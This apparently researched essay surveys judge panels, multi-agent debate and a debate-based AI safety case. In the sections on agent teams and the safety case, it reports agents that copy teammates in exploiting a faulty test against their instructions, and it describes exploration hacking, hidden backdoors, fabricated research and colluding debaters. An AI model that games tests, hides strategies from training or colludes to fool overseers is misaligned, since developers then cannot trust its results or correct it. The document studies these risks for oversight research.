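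This agreement is informative because the sceptics had been arguing that people overestimate the danger. It suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. But it is only weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since nobody has a track record of predicting events centuries ahead, and both groups may be wrong in the same direction.

### Notes that people on both sides find helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. *Community Notes by X* explains that other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if its score is high enough.

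A simple average of the ratings would let the larger political side decide which notes appear. X instead fits a model to all the ratings at once. *Understanding Birdwatch*, which uses the system's original name, gives the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient the user is, and i_n, the note's score, is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The last term measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. The model estimates the viewpoints f_u and f_n from patterns in who rates what as helpful, without data on which users are left-wing or right-wing. In practice, these viewpoints mostly reflect political ideology.

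For example, suppose that μ is 0.4, that no user is unusually lenient, and that every user's viewpoint is either −1 or +1. Two notes receive 100 ratings each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at −1 | 90 users, average rating 1 | 50 users, average rating 0.8 |
| Users at +1 | 10 users, average rating 0 | 50 users, average rating 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
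| Note's score (i_n) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Note A has the higher average, but in the model its raters' viewpoints account for most of its support. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a user at −1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a user at +1, so the low score of 0.1 fits the ratings exactly. Note B scores higher because both sides found it helpful. The real system makes further adjustments, but it favours support from both sides in this way.

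The published notes seem to be accurate, at least on one medical subject. In a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) judged about 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccination to be accurate. They did not compare these notes with ones that the system had rejected, so the figure does not show how much the scoring contributed. If 90% of the rejected notes were also accurate, the published notes would be accurate mostly because of their writers. An accurate note may also never appear if one side dislikes it, and the figure does not measure how often that happens.

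Agreement across a political divide protects only against errors that one side is more likely to make than the other. People on both sides may believe the same myth about nutrition, and a Community Note repeating it could then score well. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) also point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one, and people who coordinate their ratings might be able to imitate support from both sides.

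### Discussion and voting among copies of a model

In *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023), copies of a model answered a question separately, read one another's answers and then revised their own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 77% to 85%.

The mathematical model in *Debate or Vote* helps explain why most of the improvement from such discussions comes from the majority vote. In that model, each copy shifts its belief towards its peers' answers. This helps when most peers are right, but on average the harm when most are wrong cancels the benefit, so the expected belief in the right answer stays the same however many rounds the discussion lasts.

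That conclusion depends on the copies counting one another's answers without weighing the reasons. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the weighing of reasons to the model of debate and showed that discussion helps if, on average, the copies' criticism of what they read favours the right answer. They then trained AI models to criticise solutions in this way. A model wrote several solutions to a maths problem, and the researchers showed it two of them, often ones that reached its two most common answers. They then asked for a final answer and rewarded the model if it was correct.

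The table compares ordinary reasoning training with the added training. Each figure is an average over four sets of maths problems, with five copies of the model:

| Model | Training | Vote without discussion | Vote after one round of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With discussion training | 34.1% | 35.8% |
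| Qwen3-4B | With discussion training | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | With discussion training | 56.7% | 61.6% |

With ordinary training, discussion made almost no difference. The trained models gained from it, though the training required problems with known answers.

On most of the problem sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds and later fell. The researchers attribute this to the copies becoming more alike as they keep reading the same messages, so each further vote adds less. After a long discussion, the copies may agree only because they have read one another's answers.

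### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel of N judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when the correlation between them, r, is 0, but as only one when r is 1. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1 / r, however large the panel is.

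Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured these correlations in a July audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. For each panel, they sampled one model's verdicts repeatedly, with enough randomness for the verdicts to vary. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. At 0.94, nine verdicts would be worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.94), or a little over one independent verdict, so a developer would learn hardly more from asking the model nine times than from asking it once.

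Using different models helps, but less than one might expect:

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, asked nine times | 9 | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, asked nine times | 9 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.4 |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
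| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The panel of nine models comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by Kohli (2026). The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right 99.99% of the time. The full panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%.

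Some of the overlap occurs because every judge is more likely to get hard questions wrong. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, but this explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

The panels of three and ten come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two responses. The three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91–93% of the time. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they are wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agree. If their errors were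 independent, that figure would be below 1%.

Adding judges can make a panel more independent but less accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap and does not predict how accurate the majority will be, so it would be a mistake to add poor judges just because their errors differ.

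A panel with heavily correlated errors can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, the panel of 21 model-prompt combinations outperformed each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

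Judges can make the same mistakes even when their designs differ. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. They checked how three ordinary language models had judged the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. The language models had given the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors had been independent.

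Some of these shared answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. The human raters had often disagreed about the items on which Jev was confidently wrong, and they may have followed conventions that the models' instructions did not mention. A judge with no trusted answers to compare against cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or has misread the instructions in the same way. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to measure which errors the judges share.

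### Models that try to settle their disagreement

Agreement might mean more if the models began on opposite sides and had to work through their differences. Jiang and colleagues' method has two models do this in up to five turns. In each turn, both models identify the crux of their disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model reads the exchange and makes the final decision. This method did better than debate with two weak judges.

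Jiang and colleagues compared three judges of different ability on questions discussed by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that the method helped only the weakest judges. On average, the weakest judge on each set of questions was 6.3 points more accurate with the method than with debate, while the two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate.

When the two models agree, the judge has little left to decide. They ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. Agreement helps a weak judge, which no longer has to choose between two arguments it cannot follow. But the method also removes disagreement that a stronger judge could have learned from.

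Exactly one of the models was right at the start, but they often agreed on the wrong answer. The judge's final answer nearly always matched the one they agreed on, and it was right about 38% to 77% of the time, depending on the models and the questions. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned the right answer more often than the wrong one, so a judge would have done better to choose the answer they rejected.

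Jiang and colleagues also recorded how often each model kept or changed its answer while the two still disagreed. These records make it possible to calculate what each model's concessions were worth:

| Model | Gave way when the other was right | Gave way when the other was wrong | Likelihood ratio of giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 1.1 |
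| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o's concessions were almost no evidence that it had been wrong, because it conceded about as readily when it had been right. Kimi K2's concessions were somewhat better evidence, but their ratio was far below the imaginary opponent's 12. The models' stated confidence did not help much either, since they often reported high confidence in wrong answers they had settled on.

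None of these models lost anything by conceding. They were instructed to look for the truth together, and models already tend to change their answers when someone disagrees. Rewarding models for keeping their positions might make each concession more informative, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. They also assumed that both models were honest, and they expect a dishonest model to be as big a problem for their method as for debate.

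### Agents that see one another's work

AI systems increasingly work in teams of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. If ten agents reach the same result, they may not have confirmed it independently. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents sometimes agree because they have copied one another's cheating.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed this test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault. An agent could pass by writing code that exploited the fault, but its instructions forbade this. Among agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone.

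Vaid then put such agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so an auditor comparing the programs might have mistaken them for independent solutions.

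Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated too. They could learn from the record how to pass the test, even when the cheat was labeled "rejected".

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Adding agents to such a network would produce more agreement but not much more independent evidence.

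With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When one honest teammate openly warned about the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. A warning helped much less after the cheat had visibly passed the tests, and 82% of agents still cheated in that case. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat pass. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such cheating happens in ordinary use.

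In *Aligning AI Teams* by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), having agents review one another's work was not a reliable remedy. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and cost.

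A single agent usually chose more safely than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried requiring each programmer to get approval from a separate reviewer, from fellow programmers or from the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others.

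The agents' records suggest that teams produced less safe programs because their agents tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for about 84% of the safety gap on this task. Each agent seems to have treated the whole program as somebody else's responsibility, so nine agents could all approve their own parts without any of them having checked whether the program was safe.

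The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. With both measures, the sepsis teams did at least as well on safety as single agents. The combination worked less well for one model on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and each team consisted of copies of one model, so they could not show whether reviewers from a different model family would have caught more.

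## Could debate show that a very capable AI is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for systems that pass certain capability levels. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. They consider the danger that the agent falsifies its results.

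In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, such as whether a new monitoring method catches deceptive models. After about 12 hours, the agent sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the agent, which cannot run code, helps them choose and design experiments. That copy needs a separate safety case because it could manipulate the people it talks to.

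The developers train the agent through debate and continue the training while it works. The argument for safety has four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate answers correctly in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

"Honest" here means only that the agent's answers are correct. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

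### Has the agent learned to play well?

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. Developers would have to show that such an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged to such an equilibrium.

A theorem could establish the first point. Prover-estimator debate has such a theorem, but its proof gives no practical way to build the debaters. Developers could support the second point by showing that further training brings little improvement. The evidence for the third is weak. Computers can quickly solve some simple games in which one player moves first, but only when every option can be listed in a table, which is not true of debate.

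The agent could also keep training from finding the best strategies by never trying them, since reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. Suppose the agent, playing the critic, could expose a fabricated table by asking for the raw data, but never asks. Training then cannot reward the question, so the proposer goes on fabricating tables without losing. The rewards level off just as they would if the players had no better moves left. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it.

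The avoidance does not have to be perfect. If the critic asks for the raw data once in 100 critiques, training will soon reinforce the question because it works. If it asks once in a billion, a training run with ten million critiques has only about a 1% chance of including the question.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for such evidence:

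- Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and keep the best, to see how much reward a model should be able to find.
- They could freeze the proposer and continue training the critic. If the proposer's reward then falls sharply, the critic had been missing good attacks.
- They could train a second model to predict how much reward remains undiscovered.
- They could study the model's internal workings for signs that some further training data would have an unusually large effect.

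None of these methods yet provides a robust guarantee. For instance, training the critic further reveals nothing if it keeps avoiding the same questions. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and expect that closing it will require new ways to look inside the model. They still prefer this problem to detecting "scheming" directly, because scheming is hard to define, whereas missed reward can in principle be measured.

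Even a good exploration guarantee is useful only if the judge rewards the right things. Otherwise, an AI that explores more thoroughly will find more ways to fool the judge.

### Does playing well require correct answers?

Nobody can check all the agent's answers directly, so the second claim relies on comparing debate with a process too large to carry out. In that process, the debaters would write out the whole tree of arguments, and a person, or a model imitating one, would judge the end of every branch. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process gives mostly true answers.

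The theorem for prover-estimator debate supports the first part if the arguments are stable enough to hold despite small errors in their parts. The sketch provides no evidence that arguments about AI research are usually this stable. When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, so the agent becomes less useful but not more dangerous.

The second part is harder to support. Some true conclusions rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. For example, a researcher may rightly suspect that a result is too clean without being able to say why. False conclusions may also survive debate, because a debater can use the same term with different meanings in different branches of the argument. Cross-examination would expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

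People also make systematic errors. Developers could measure these in subjects such as mathematics, where they know the answers, but the results might not carry over to research questions. Because human judgments are slow, the judge in the sketch is an AI model that imitates them. That model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps to help the agent it is judging. Tests might show that the judge is incapable of such deception, but this becomes harder to show as judges become more capable.

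### Keeping the agent honest in use

An agent that behaved well in training might behave differently once it is doing real research, either because the work is unfamiliar or because it was only pretending to behave well. Under the third claim, training therefore never ends. Every action goes to a debate about whether it was the right next step, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. They would need to show that they retrain often enough and that every copy receives the updates.

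Retraining corrects mistakes only after the agent has made them. If the judge were perfect, the total harm, compared with what a fully aligned agent would cause, would be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions. (An aligned agent is one that does what its developers intend.) Because of the square root, 100 times as many decisions would raise this limit only tenfold. If debate itself leaves a share of errors ε′, the limit gains a second term, ρ × ε′ × T, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions because retraining does not remove those errors.

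Both terms are small only if ρ is small. If one decision could destroy everything of value, the formula allows for that too.

### Many small errors or one catastrophe

The fourth claim is that the agent cannot do unacceptable damage with the errors it still makes. Since developers cannot know which errors those will be, Buhl and colleagues assume that a hostile and competent agent chooses them. They consider false papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the data centre, but work out the argument only for false papers.

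They argue that producing a convincing false paper requires several bad actions, such as faking data, running a misleading experiment and hiding both. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker also debates it several times, and the developers discard the paper unless it passes every time.

For example, suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, or one error per run on average, and that errors are independent. If producing a false paper takes ten bad actions, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. But if one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same error rate gives a 63% chance of catastrophe in each run.

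The first figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. A hostile agent could behave perfectly in nine runs, take ten bad actions in the tenth, and still average one per run. The developers would need evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over many runs. But each run uses the same model, so separate runs might follow the same plan without communicating. The agent could also write papers that mislead without stating anything false, which a debate about whether their claims are true would not catch.

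The third and fourth claims fail for systems that could cause a catastrophe with a single action. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several proposed actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough. They expect the sketch to be more useful for early, contained systems that help with the research needed to make later systems safe.

### How well can anyone judge safety research?

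The safety case depends on noticing bad research, which is hard even for specialists. According to Yudelson and colleagues, people in earlier work did poorly at telling real research code from subtly sabotaged code. Debate barely helped an AI judge with the same task. Another method, in which many agents each looked for one specific kind of sabotage, did better than a lone judge by about 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but that difference could be due to chance.

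Current models may rarely try to sabotage research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but a safety case needs to cover an agent skilled enough to hide what it does.

Judging research plans is a separate problem, and it matters for the copy of the agent that helps choose experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final set kept only judgments that they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs.

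Even on these pairs, they estimated that human researchers would agree with the chosen answers only 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60%. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

These scores measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But if experts cannot agree on which research is worth doing, developers have no reliable answers for training or testing a judge.

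### When the gap in ability grows

A safety case for today's systems may not hold for stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how success at oversight changes as the overseen model grows more capable relative to its overseer.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. The overseer's chance of winning is

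1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each of four games, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

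They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For example, suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of the opponent's general ability reduces that advantage by one point. If the target is 400 points stronger than the overseer, direct oversight works 76% of the time. With two equal steps, each succeeds 91% of the time, so both succeed 83% of the time. With four, the overall success rate falls to 80% because more steps can fail.

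Even with the best number of steps, their estimates for a general gap of 400 points were low:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

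Debate has by far the highest figure, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. A verdict with 51.7% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07.

The way the ratings change is more encouraging for debate. On one set of factual questions, stronger models were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at defeating judges, presumably because a stronger model argues both sides more skilfully. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the opponent's rating rose much faster than the overseer's. Stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, although their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

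The debate result assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues also told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, so the experiment could not test a model that had learned better ways to deceive a judge.

Their last calculation assumes that each time developers use an oversight method, there is a 1% chance that they permanently lose control of the AI. The chance that they are still in control falls below one half after 69 uses. A safety case therefore has to consider how often developers will use the method.

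### What Google DeepMind wants from debate training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a more immediate purpose for debate. They expect companies to use today's AI models to score the next generation's work, because people cannot read records that run to millions of tokens and many tasks have no automatic test. People would instead write the debate rules, audit samples of the results and improve the rules.

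Debate is meant to make those scores more accurate and so keep bad habits from spreading. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the tests its program is supposed to pass, and the judge rewards it. If this happens often enough, the agent may learn more generally that any means of reaching a goal is acceptable. A critic could prevent this by pointing out the altered tests. Kenton and colleagues see this as the main benefit of debate for alignment, ahead of training on special examples of honesty. Their experiment used mathematics problems and did not measure whether debate prevents cheating from spreading to other behaviour.

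They also warn against adding debate too late, because two models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that are not yet inclined to collude, and to train them to compete before they become more capable. Developers could then sometimes run full debates during use to catch bad behaviour. This makes the models' starting point part of the argument, as the exploration guarantee does in the safety case.

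### Yudkowsky and Irving on aligning superintelligence

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the safety case sketch, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that each began by stating beliefs he thought the other might reject. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the problem of aligning AI far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

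In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Yudkowsky and his co-authors argue more fully that AI progress does not stop at human level and can pass it quickly. They give the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. They argue that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue its own goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. They therefore call for an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe.

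The debate safety case assumes that the agent is only slightly better than people, which is a serious problem if AI passes through that stage in a few months. Developers would then have little time to use such an agent before they face systems to which the case does not apply.

In their sketch, Irving and his co-authors reply that people do not have to solve superalignment unaided. They need an agent good enough to help with the research, in a setting where its occasional errors do little harm. Irving and his co-authors also argue that a proven limit on an agent's error rate should make people more confident that it is not badly misaligned, and that the errors people fail to catch may tend to be less serious. Neither argument rules out an agent that saves its errors for the few occasions when they matter most, which is why the exploration guarantee is so important to Irving's side.

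Irving considers the existing evidence insufficient. In a comment on prover-estimator debate, he called for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Yudkowsky could remain pessimistic even if debate passed all such experiments, because a method that works with current models could still fail with much stronger ones.

Paul Christiano, another co-author of the original debate proposal, also worries that there may be little time. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. People would then have to judge whether that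 solution was right, possibly before anyone had found a way to provide an exploration guarantee.
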